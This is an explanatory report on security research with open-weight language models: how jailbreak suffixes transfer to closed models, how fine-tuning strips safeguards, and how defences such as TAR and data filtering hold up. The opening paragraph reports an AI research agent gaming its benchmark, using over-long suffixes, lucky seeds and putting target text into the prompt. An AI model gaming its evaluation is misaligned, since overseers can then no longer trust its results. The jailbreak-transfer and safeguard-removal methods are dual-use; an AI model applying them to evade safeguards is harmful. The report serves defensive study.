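The agent also cheated in one run. After it ran out of real improvements, it began to use longer suffixes than the rules allowed and to search for lucky random starting points, which improved its score without making the attacks work any better on new requests. GPT-5.5, which the team tested in the same role, noticed within eight attempts that it could put the target text into the starting prompt. Research of this kind therefore needs tests that the agent cannot see.

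The team released all of the attacks for several reasons. They did not think the new algorithms made jailbreaks much stronger, and the algorithms work only for someone who has the target's weights. The vulnerabilities exist whether or not anyone writes about them, so the team argued that silence would help only attackers who find them independently.

These algorithms need a model's weights, so attackers cannot run them directly on closed models. A company that uses GPT-OSS-Safeguard as its filter is still exposed, because an attacker can download the same model and prepare suffixes on their own computer. The experiment with the library also shows that published attacks help whoever writes the next one, including criminals. But keeping the results secret would probably have given defenders little extra time, because an attacker with a commercial coding agent and the same public code could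 have run this search too.

### How much security research uses open models?

Nobody appears to have published a count of security papers that use open-weight models. The closest figures come from *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026), which searched 21 million scientific articles and found 157,446 that used language models between January 2023 and June 2026. Of the 2026 papers, 44.0% of those that used a single family of models chose an open-weight one, and 87.2% of those that used several families included at least one. These papers come from all the sciences, and the study does not give separate figures for security.

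The figures are also weak evidence of how many researchers needed the weights, since people can prompt an open model through an online service, like a closed one. Miller and colleagues' sample can't be used to estimate that number because they selected papers for needing weights. The 72 papers that Evertz and colleagues reviewed would be a better sample, but the review recorded mistakes in method, not the kind of access each paper used.

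Dunivin's data show how much research depends on a few companies' decisions. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, appeared in 62.1% of the 2026 papers that used several model families. The share of these papers using Meta's Llama fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3% in 2026. Many of the studies of attacks and defences discussed so far used Llama models, and later researchers can repeat them because copies of the models remain available. Whether they can do similar work on newer systems depends on which companies continue to release weights.

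### What researchers have learned without weights

Black-box research has exposed weaknesses that open models could not have revealed. The outsiders who broke Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers had no access to the filters' parameters, and neither did the FAR.AI team that found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. Both groups were testing complete products, with filters and monitoring around the model. A researcher who downloads an open model gets only the model, or the model with filters that the user can switch off.

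Results from open models may also fail to apply to closed ones. Evertz and colleagues found that 47.2% of the papers they reviewed drew some conclusions about models the researchers had not tested, often larger and more capable ones. They consider it a mistake to extend security findings from small open models to large commercial ones without checking.

Querying a closed model can reveal some of what a company means to hide. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) used answers to ordinary queries to reconstruct the final layer of two of OpenAI's smaller models, for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder, which was sensible for security but also closed off a method of research.

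*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send queries may miss failures that gradients, activations or further training would expose. Finding no failures is therefore weaker evidence of safety when the auditor lacks access to the weights. Designers of image defences had the same problem, because the failure of a weak attack did not show that a defence worked. Casper et al. add that auditors need information that is not in the weights, such as how the developer trained the model and what the developer's own tests found.

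### Could supervised access replace open weights?

The 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues argues for deeper access, but not necessarily for public release. It suggests that auditors could work through a special interface, on the company's premises, or under a legal agreement, so that the weights never leave the company's control. An auditor could compute gradients, record activations and train a modified copy under any of these arrangements.

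Government institutes already get more access than ordinary customers do. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had given the American and British institutes versions of its systems with different levels of protection, and that it had fixed weaknesses they found. This is evidence that supervised testing can improve a defence. But the company chose the testers, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

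Programmes for academic researchers tend to offer less access. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, for example, has subsidised queries, which makes black-box work cheaper but gives researchers no further access to the model. Longpre and colleagues judged such programmes a poor substitute for independent access because they admit few people, are underfunded and depend on the company whose product is being studied.

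Companies also have reasons to limit what they reveal. Miller and colleagues list intellectual property, competition and revenue, and the reconstruction of OpenAI's final layers shows that the concern about intellectual property is realistic. A competitor would learn far more from an interface that returned gradients or activations than from one that returns text.

Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour to address the problem of permission. A company would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing its models in good faith, provided they follow rules for disclosing what they find. The company would give up little, since the promise reveals nothing about the model, but researchers would have the same black-box access as before.

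Developers could also give researchers a model before everyone else gets it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues recommend research on staged release, in which a developer starts with partial access and watches for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. Outside testers could then find faults while the developer can still fix them, which is not reliably possible once people have their own copies.

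Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in *International AI Safety Report* that companies with closed models often adopt safety techniques that others developed on open models. If so, closed products already benefit from research that their owners did not have to supervise. The most capable models don't need to be open for this to happen, since GCG and the refusal direction both came from research on models well behind the best of their time.

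Supervised access could therefore give a chosen group of researchers much of what open weights offer, if companies were willing to provide it. It is a weaker replacement for everyone else's research, because a programme has to select its members before anyone knows who will find the flaw. Supervised access also lasts only as long as the company supports it. A safe harbour would protect someone testing a current model, but it could not help them recheck a result on a model the company has withdrawn.

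## Do attacks developed on open models work on closed ones?

Some attacks developed on open models also work on closed ones, with success rates from almost zero to about 90%, depending on the attack and on how similar the two models are. This transfer is the main technical objection to open weights as a research tool, because an attacker could download a model, make thousands of failed attempts where no company can see them, and send only the finished prompt to a closed model.

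### Why attacks transfer

Szegedy and colleagues noticed transfer in 2013 and tested whether it came from shared training data. They split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on the first half, and a third, the same size as the first network, on the second half. Altered images that fooled the first network every time also fooled the second 26.2% of the time and the third 5.9% of the time. Random noise of similar strength caused errors in only 2–3% of images. When they enlarged the changes by more than half, the rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise still caused errors in under 3% of images. Networks can therefore share weaknesses even when they share no training images, though attacks then transfer less often.

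In the linear classifier used earlier, moving every colour value slightly against the sign of its weight lowered a cat picture's score by 0.96. Part of that attack can carry over to another classifier. Suppose a second one learned from similar pictures, and its weights are the same size and have the same sign at 75% of the positions. The altered picture lowers its score by

0.96 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.48

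because the changes at the other 25% of positions now raise the score. That is enough to mislabel a cat picture with a score of 0.4 but not one with a score of 0.9. Doubling every change would restore the full 0.96. An attacker can also work on several source classifiers at once. If three of them each agree with the target at 75% of positions, independently of one another, the majority sign agrees at about 84%, and the effect rises from 0.48 to 0.66.

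This explanation fits deep networks less well. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared five ImageNet networks and found that their gradients were perpendicular to each other, so similar weights cannot be the explanation. However, the boundaries where the networks switched from one label to another lined up well. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) also found that different models' boundaries lie close together. It estimated that adversarial examples occupy a region with about 25 dimensions, and the more dimensions such regions have, the more likely those of two models are to overlap. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) links transfer to networks learning many of the same fragile features, so that altering those features causes errors in all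 of them.

Transfer also depends on the attacker's goal. When Liu and colleagues wanted any wrong label, 61% to 95% of the images made to fool one network also fooled another, although the changes were large, at about 23 steps on the 0–255 scale. When they wanted a particular wrong label, it almost never transferred until they built the images using several networks together. Some of those images also fooled Clarifai, a commercial service whose model and training data the team did not know. A jailbreak resembles the harder task of getting a particular label, because the attacker wants a particular kind of answer.

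### Substitute models

An attacker without a suitable open model can train a local substitute. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) started with a small set of images, such as ten of each digit, had the target label them, and trained a local network on those labels. They then shifted each image in a direction that changed the local network's output, had the target label the new images, and trained again. Images of random noise did not work because they revealed too little about where the target's labels change.

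The team then attacked the local network and sent the altered inputs to the target. A classifier hosted by MetaMind mislabelled 84.24% of them. With simpler substitutes, the rates were 96.19% for a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% for one hosted by Google. The substitute has usable gradients even if a defence masks the target's gradients, so the attack also got past some defences that blocked direct attacks. Substitutes do not need to closely resemble the target's design. According to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), neural networks and logistic regression could stand in for every type of classifier tested except decision trees.

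Developers of open chatbots have sometimes unintentionally built something close to a substitute for a closed model. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it had learned to imitate ChatGPT before anyone used it to develop attacks on closed models.

### Transfer of GCG suffixes in 2023

Zou and colleagues ran GCG, their search method for adversarial suffixes, on two sizes of Vicuna, an open chatbot. In another run they added two sizes of Guanaco, a second open chatbot. They then tested the suffixes on closed models with 388 harmful requests. The last column of the table counts a request as answered if any of three suffixes worked, or if the three joined together did.

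| Target | No suffix | Suffix from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The figures for PaLM-2, a Google model, favour the attack because the team sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one was harmful. The paper's text gives slightly higher figures than its table for the best results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

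Adding Guanaco greatly increased success on Claude 1 but slightly reduced it on GPT-4. In the run with four source models, transfer improved during the first half of the search and then declined, probably because the suffix became too specific to those models.

The attack almost always failed on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues thought the high success rate on GPT-3.5 might be misleading, because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers and image attacks transfer much better between a model and its imitator. They suggested building similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4 as a test. Suffixes built on LLaMA models trained on Claude's answers did transfer better than others on average, but that average covers several targets, so it does not show whether imitating Claude makes Claude easier to attack. The team also got Claude 2 to answer a request by first playing a word game that replaced the request's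 key terms, so the low success rate on Claude 2 applies only to the automated attack.

### Are the suffixes universal?

Meade and colleagues (*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, 2024) tested whether adversarial suffixes transfer among 13 open models and found that they did so inconsistently. They attributed much of the difference to how developers had trained the models to refuse. Models trained on examples of good answers often refused harmful requests but were highly vulnerable to suffixes. Models trained to prefer better answers over worse ones (preference optimisation) were extremely hard to jailbreak, even with suffixes optimised directly on them.

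This undermines the claim that a suffix from one model will work on most others. But the study did not test closed models, and the pattern has exceptions. Meta had trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on preferences too, yet a single GCG suffix worked on most requests to it. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that suffixes can transfer even when optimised on only one model and one request. Its method adds a term to the search to suppress the model's internal safety feature. Suffixes built on Llama-3 succeeded 90% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 86% on GPT-4o-mini. Poor transfer can therefore result from a weak attack as well as from a robust target.

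Similarity between models explains some of these conflicting results. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open models in 380 pairings. Jailbreaks were more likely to transfer when they were strong on the source model and when the two models had similar internal representations of text. No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer, and the link between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. These results are correlations, and an attacker cannot measure a closed model's representations to choose the best source model.

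### Tests on newer closed models

Suffixes that look like gibberish now transfer poorly to most of the newer closed models tested. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used GCG to build prompt injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The injections succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, injections built for a single task succeeded 1.9% of the time and a universal version 7.7%. Within the Qwen family, rates were roughly 22% to 36%. The test counted only attacks that had already worked on Qwen3-4B, so failures there do not explain the low rates.

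In 2023, one suffix succeeded on 34.5% of requests to GPT-4, but that test used jailbreaks and a different source model, so comparing the two studies does not measure the decline exactly. *TAO-Attack* (2026) allows a closer comparison with earlier work because it also optimised jailbreak suffixes on Vicuna-7B. Its improved method succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models. A high average success rate across closed models can therefore depend on including an older model.

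Readable attacks transfer better. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), an automated search wrote fake conversations that prepared gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to answer a harmful request. The researchers sent the 40 most successful attacks unchanged to closed models. Seven (17.5%) produced harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.7, three of which received the maximum harm score. Six (15%) produced harmful answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, two of which received the maximum score. The attacks transferred far more often to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The rates are imprecise because the researchers sent only 40 attacks. Even if the 40 are treated as a random sample, the range for Opus 4.7 is roughly 9% to 32%.

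Attacks built on gpt-oss may have worked on GPT-5 because the two models share a developer, but this cannot explain the results on Gemini. More direct evidence comes from models that accept images. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) paired closed models from Alibaba and Zhipu with open ones from the same companies, and paired GPT-4o with MiniGPT-4. Attacks transferred better with these pairings than with random ones.

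Closed models also differ in their weaknesses, so an attacker can learn only so much from practising on a single model. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 attack three closed models 60 times each in several scenarios. When the target had to protect a secret, the attacker succeeded 38 times against another copy of Opus 4.6, 14 times against GPT-5.4 and 12 times against Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the attacker used false authority to get a research paper accepted, it never succeeded against Opus 4.6, but it succeeded once against GPT-5.4 and 47 times against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

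### Have open models helped companies repair closed ones?

Researchers have warned companies about these attacks, but documented fixes are harder to find. Papernot and colleagues told MetaMind, Amazon and Google about their attack. Before publishing GCG, Zou and colleagues told the companies whose closed models they had attacked, and expected some of the exact strings to stop working. Neither team reported that a company had fixed the underlying weakness.

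Blocking a published string fixes little, because the same search can produce another. *TAO-Attack* reached 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo with a suffix built on the same kind of model that Zou and colleagues had used, which suggests that this older target stayed vulnerable. Newer models resist such suffixes better. Their developers may have learned from GCG, but changes in general safety training could have had the same effect.

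Transfer may also help defenders. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) investigates whether small models can screen prompts for larger ones, since a jailbreak that works on the large model may visibly affect the small one too. In one example, a prompt built for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 also got an unsafe reply from a 125-million-parameter model.

Another approach is to change the model so that attacks stop transferring to it. *Snare* (2026) gave open models a small amount of extra training to disrupt suffix searches, and found that suffixes then hardly transferred in either direction between the original and the retrained copy. This could help a company that builds a product on public weights. But Tramèr and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a model can resist transferred attacks and still be vulnerable to direct ones.

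### What open weights add for attackers

Closed models would still have jailbreaks if no open model existed. People find them by hand, and automated attackers find them by revising prompts after each reply. When Jain and colleagues used the three closed models as both attackers and targets, the attackers won 108 of 945 contests (11.4%) without access to any model's weights.

Attackers can also develop their attacks on a cheaper closed model. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), which tests attacks that plant text in an AI agent's memory, tuned attacks on GPT-5-mini and reused them unchanged on GPT-5. When the agent searched its stored text for relevant passages, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time on GPT-5-mini and 70% on GPT-5. With a different memory system, they succeeded 85% of the time on GPT-5-mini and never on GPT-5.

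What open weights add is gradients and privacy. A GCG search tries so many candidates that it would be expensive and conspicuous on a commercial service. On a downloaded model nobody sees them. The attacker then needs only a few queries to the real target, and even a low transfer rate can be enough. If 40 finished prompts each had an independent 2% chance of working, at least one would work with probability

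1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

The true chance is probably lower, because a model that resists one GCG suffix is likely to resist others.

The effect therefore favours attackers, but it now looks small for gibberish suffixes aimed at unrelated closed models. It is larger for readable attacks and for closed models with a close open relative, so a company that releases a small version of its best model may expose its own product more than its competitors'. Nobody appears to have directly measured how much open weights help attackers. A direct test would give two groups the same time and budget to attack a closed model, and let only one group practise on open weights.

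## Can an open model's safeguards survive attempts to remove them?

With the methods tested so far, safeguards built into an open model do not survive a determined attacker. Someone who has downloaded a model doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can retrain it until it stops refusing requests. Several teams have tried to make this retraining difficult, but other researchers have found these defences much easier to undo than the designers reported. A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves an attacker less to recover.

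### What a developer can no longer do after release

Casper and colleagues explain that once a model's weights are public, users can switch off any filters, and the developer can no longer monitor users or recall the model. At the time of their review, people were downloading OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. People in different countries may also modify an open model over several rounds, which makes it hard to establish who introduced a harmful behaviour.

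Some open models have few safeguards to remove. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI gave Z.AI's GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

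Someone has often already published a version of an open model with its safeguards removed. Casper (2025) reported in a November talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, that searching Hugging Face for two common labels turned up about 7,000 models deliberately fine-tuned to have no safeguards. This count is rough, since a keyword search can list several copies of one model and miss others that lack the label. Still, it means that many people who want an unprotected model don't need to know how to train one. Modified open image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

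### Measuring an attacker's effort

The attacker in this threat model has the weights and may change them in any way, limited only by data, computing power and skill. Researchers usually measure the attacker's effort in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly after a batch of examples. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker limited to, for example, 500 steps. They exclude anyone able to spend a significant fraction of the model's original training cost, since that person could train a new model without safeguards.

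Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a defence can only make removal more burdensome. The number of training steps an attacker needs is a crude measure of that burden, because the computation in each step depends on the size of the model and of the batch. They warn that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it unclear whether collecting suitable training data would slow an attacker down more.

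### Refusal training and unlearning

Most developers rely on training a model to refuse harmful requests. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies from 2023 and 2024 in which a few steps of fine-tuning removed this safeguard. Some of these studies found that people could remove it by accident while fine-tuning a model on harmless examples.

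Refusal training changes how a model responds to a dangerous question but does not remove the information needed to answer it. "Unlearning" methods are meant to remove that information, usually by training the model further on the material it should forget. They have not worked much better. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can reverse unlearning with fewer than 100 training examples. One pass through 100 examples takes about seven training steps with a batch size of 16.

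### Tamper-resistant training

Tamirisa and colleagues adapted adversarial training to this problem in a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). Because the attacker alters the model's weights instead of an image, they trained a model against simulated attempts to retrain it.

TAR starts with a model that has already gone through a conventional unlearning procedure, and then runs two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop simulates the attacker by fine-tuning the model on dangerous material for 64 steps. The outer loop checks how much the tampered version has recovered and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Each adjustment is followed by new simulated attacks, for 750 rounds. The outer loop solves this problem:

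minimise over θ: λ₁ · average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the original weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is low when the tampered model still lacks knowledge of the dangerous subject. L_retain is low when the untampered model still predicts ordinary text well and its internal representations of that text are unchanged. The two λ values set the balance between these losses.

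Computing the exact gradient would require working backwards through all 64 steps of the attack. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as a fixed amount added to each weight. Suppose one weight is 2, the attack moves it to 5, and L_TR has a slope of 3 there. If we ignore the second term and set λ₁ to 1 and the step size to 0.1, the outer loop lowers the original weight by 0.3, to 1.7. The next simulated attack starts from 1.7.

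The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When the team used it to maximise the attacker's own loss, as an earlier method had done, the attacker's loss shot up for the first few steps and then fell back to a low level. Rewarding entropy, which is highest when a model assigns the same probability to every possible next word, worked better. With this choice of L_TR, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

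The team tested TAR on Llama-3-8B with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons and hacking but not itself hazardous. Random guessing scores 25%. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier unlearning method, before and after fine-tuning attacks. The post-attack figures are averages over 24 to 26 attack variants, most of them 500 steps long.

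| Subject | No defence | RMU before | RMU after | TAR before | TAR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

On these figures, the attacks restored most of what RMU had suppressed but little of what TAR had. TAR also lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions by an average of 10.6 points.

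A second version of TAR, meant to protect refusals instead of removing knowledge, gave much less protection. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% on the ordinary one. They succeeded 84.8% of the time on a model trained with Circuit Breakers, which had resisted many jailbreak prompts.

### How small changes to the attack defeated TAR

Qi and colleagues, including Nicholas Carlini, retested TAR and a related defence called RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal representations of harmful text towards random noise. They mostly used kinds of fine-tuning that the defences were meant to withstand.

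The original tests of RepNoise always fed the training examples to the attack in the same order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. In two of the three settings, the most successful run left the model about as harmful as one with no defence. They also ran three of the original attacks on TAR five times each. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised biosecurity accuracy to about 45%. In the repeated runs, the best result for each of the three attacks exceeded 60%. An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result, so a defence has to hold in every run.

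Averaging over attacks had hidden another weakness. The first version of the TAR paper listed 28 attacks, of which only two used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves found that LoRA largely broke the defence. Suppose that 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and the other two raise it to 65%. The average is

(26 × 25% + 2 × 65%) / 28 ≈ 28%

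which looks like near-total success, although the attacker has two methods that work.

Qi and colleagues then looked at why some attacks on TAR failed. The gradients were enormous at the start of fine-tuning, and they suspected that the resulting updates damaged the model before it could relearn anything. When they used a standard technique to stabilise the early steps, the loss fell smoothly and the attack worked reliably. TAR's effect here closely resembles gradient masking in image defences, which obstructed the attacker's search but left the weakness in place. Tamirisa and colleagues had rejected the earlier loss for a similar fault, since it disrupted only the first few steps of an attack.

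The safeguards also failed to remove the dangerous knowledge. Retraining the TAR model on biology text chosen to exclude the weapons-related material largely restored its accuracy on the weapons-related questions. Retraining the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples brought back much of its harmful behaviour. This training data could not have taught the models the harmful material, so both must have retained it. Qi and colleagues raised the first public TAR model's accuracy on the same weapons-related questions from 25% to over 45% without retraining, by putting the questions in the model's usual chat format and reading its full answers.

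TAR's designers released a second model that fixed the formatting problem, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama model. The TAR paper had measured the loss of general knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer without writing a coherent sentence. The second model also complied with harmful requests on other subjects more often, at 32.2% against 22.2% on one benchmark.

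Tamirisa and colleagues first claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In a revised version of their paper, which cites the retest, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that both defences might still make attacks harder in some cases, and that better versions may be possible. They were mainly worried about the testing, partly because policymakers had begun to suggest using durable safeguards to manage the risks of open models.

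They drew the comparison with image defences themselves, and hoped that the new field would avoid a decade of broken claims. Its task is harder in one respect, because testers can cover only a small part of what an attacker might try. A designer who protects an image classifier can limit the attacker to changes of size ε and then search that range thoroughly, but an attacker who holds the weights has no such limit, and can vary the data, the training software, the number of steps and the method of changing the weights.

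### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from learning dangerous biology in the first place. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of these models, they removed documents related to biological weapons from the training text.

Checking hundreds of millions of documents with a language model would take a lot of computation, so the team used two stages. A simple program first looked for words on a list, such as "pathogen". Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the main training text, needed no further check. A small classifier checked the rest and removed those it classified as dangerous. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more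 listed terms.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They did much worse on questions related to biological weapons, and in some tests no better than guessing. Multiple-choice questions can overstate what a model knows. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original biosecurity test, so the team dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. In a separate test, the team removed the list of options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer.

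The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects, over almost 10,000 steps. The models resisted relearning the subjects throughout, more than ten times as long as models protected by other methods. This training took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips and used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, so an attacker could train further and still spend only a small fraction of the cost of a new model. The test does not show how much longer the retraining would have to be to succeed.

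The 10,000 steps deserve the same caution as TAR's original 5,000, because in both cases the designers tested their own defence. Casper and colleagues write that the best tamper-resistant methods last only several hundred steps when outsiders test them, and in his talk Casper said a couple of hundred at best. He and O'Brien both worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so their preference for filtering is not independent either. But *Deep Ignorance* compared defences in a single set-up, where the filtered models passed a test much like the one that TAR and RepNoise had failed. Retraining on Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breakers but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological weapons.

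### When the attacker supplies the missing information

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when somebody provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the relevant abstract. Models trained on filtered data did well when given the abstract. Adding Circuit Breakers to filtering made the models resist this attack too, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

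How much this weakness matters depends on what the attacker can find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search tool could read the papers directly, so a model that only repeats them adds little. But a model might explain a difficult paper or connect several. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search for technical information better than beginners do, and they expect the same of models. If so, a filtered model would be a poorer assistant even with internet access. As far as they know, nobody has tested this on large models.

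The evidence that Casper and colleagues reviewed suggests that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering, but less well for narrow scientific topics or simple behaviour such as writing abuse. Hacking is a difficult case because attacking and protecting a computer system require the same knowledge. OpenAI's researchers reported that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, but companies publish too little about their filters for anyone to say why it failed there and worked in *Deep Ignorance*. The *Deep Ignorance* filter also discarded many harmless documents, which could matter more to a company selling a model to biologists than to a research team.

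O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filtered models by teaching them false information about biological threats. They had Claude rewrite thousands of papers to include errors and added the results to the training data. This barely slowed later attacks and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. The team suspected the false papers had made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

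### Retraining for harm before release

If a developer cannot count on safeguards surviving, it can test how dangerous its model would be without them by fine-tuning the model for harmful tasks before release and measuring what it can then do.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss by deliberately tampering with it and published the work as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported such tests before release. They examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. The documentation for six described some filtering or selection of data for safety, although for some this meant data used late in training. Only gpt-oss's documentation reported tests with deliberate tampering, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. The developers may have done more than they published.

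*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from public documents and provides software for testing open models with their safeguards removed. Without such tests, a developer that adds only superficial safeguards can report reassuring results. However, a developer's own attempt at misuse gives only a lower bound on what outsiders might achieve with better methods or more time.

### Unsolved problems in 2026

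Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems, from choosing training data to tracing models after release. One is that most tests of tamper resistance use fine-tuning, although people can also weaken safeguards by deleting parts of a network, merging it with another, or compressing it. Another is that researchers have not agreed whether to measure an attack by steps, data, computation or human effort.

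Measuring a model only before and after an attack can also mislead. Safety might collapse early in a fine-tuning run, while the model is still useful, and an attacker can stop then even if further training would make the model incoherent. *TamperTest*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, therefore tracks both safety and general ability throughout the run, and it found failures in existing defences.

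Larger models may change the cost of an attack. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200, and knows of no rigorous study of how resistance changes with size. If the cost of a step grew in proportion to the number of parameters and the number of steps stayed the same, an attack on a model with a trillion parameters would cost

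$200 × 1,000 / 6.9 ≈ $29,000

This would deter a casual user but not a well-funded group. The second assumption is a guess, because larger models might need more steps to relearn a subject, or far fewer.

In one form of staged release that Casper and colleagues discuss, the developer keeps some layers on its own servers and lets users run the rest. This slows the model down because the servers and the user's computer have to exchange data for every token. Attackers can also often reconstruct the withheld layers if there are few of them. Encrypting the whole model would hide more, but current methods handle only tens of millions of parameters, and most chatbots have billions.

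Copies of an open model are also hard to trace. A developer can embed a hidden signature in the weights to identify copies, but ordinary changes such as fine-tuning or compression can make the signature undetectable. Finding out which models on a site the size of Hugging Face descend from which others would take millions of comparisons.

The newest studies question whether resistance to fine-tuning is the right goal. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that someone running a model on their own computer can often manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources than retraining requires. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that several recent defences fail against simple attacks that involve no fine-tuning. These defences are designed for an attacker who has to teach the model harmful behaviour, but most models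 learned plenty of harmful material in their original training, and an attacker only has to draw it out. This is a further reason to filter the training data, although filtering can't protect models that people have already downloaded.

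## Does the security case for open-source software apply to model weights?

The security case for open-source software applies only partly to model weights, although supporters of open models often argue that publishing weights improves security in the same way. Outsiders do find problems in open models that the developers missed, but they cannot read weights as they read code, and a fix may never reach the copies that people have already downloaded. Some of the most serious dangers also come from abilities that work as the developer intended, so there is no flaw to fix.

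### How openness protects software

Attackers can often find flaws in a program without its source code, so keeping the code secret gives users little lasting protection. Publishing the code lets anyone who depends on the program look for flaws, including experts the developer could never hire. Programmers can usually fix a reported flaw within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the fix. Even people who oppose releasing the most capable AI models accept this case for software. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, credit open development with making Linux cheap to maintain and good enough to compete with Windows and macOS, whose owners had far more resources.

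Openness does not help every defender. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) summarises the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publication favours the defender in software, because flaws are hard to keep secret and news of a flaw prompts programmers to fix it. By contrast, an army that published a map of its minefields would help the enemy and learn little in return.

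Security researchers have argued about when to publish software flaws, because publication also informs attackers. If researchers tell only the software's maker, the company may delay the repair while users remain unaware of the risk. If they publish immediately, attackers can exploit the flaw before it is fixed. Coordinated disclosure, also called responsible disclosure, is a compromise in which the researcher tells the company first, allows time for a patch, and then publishes.

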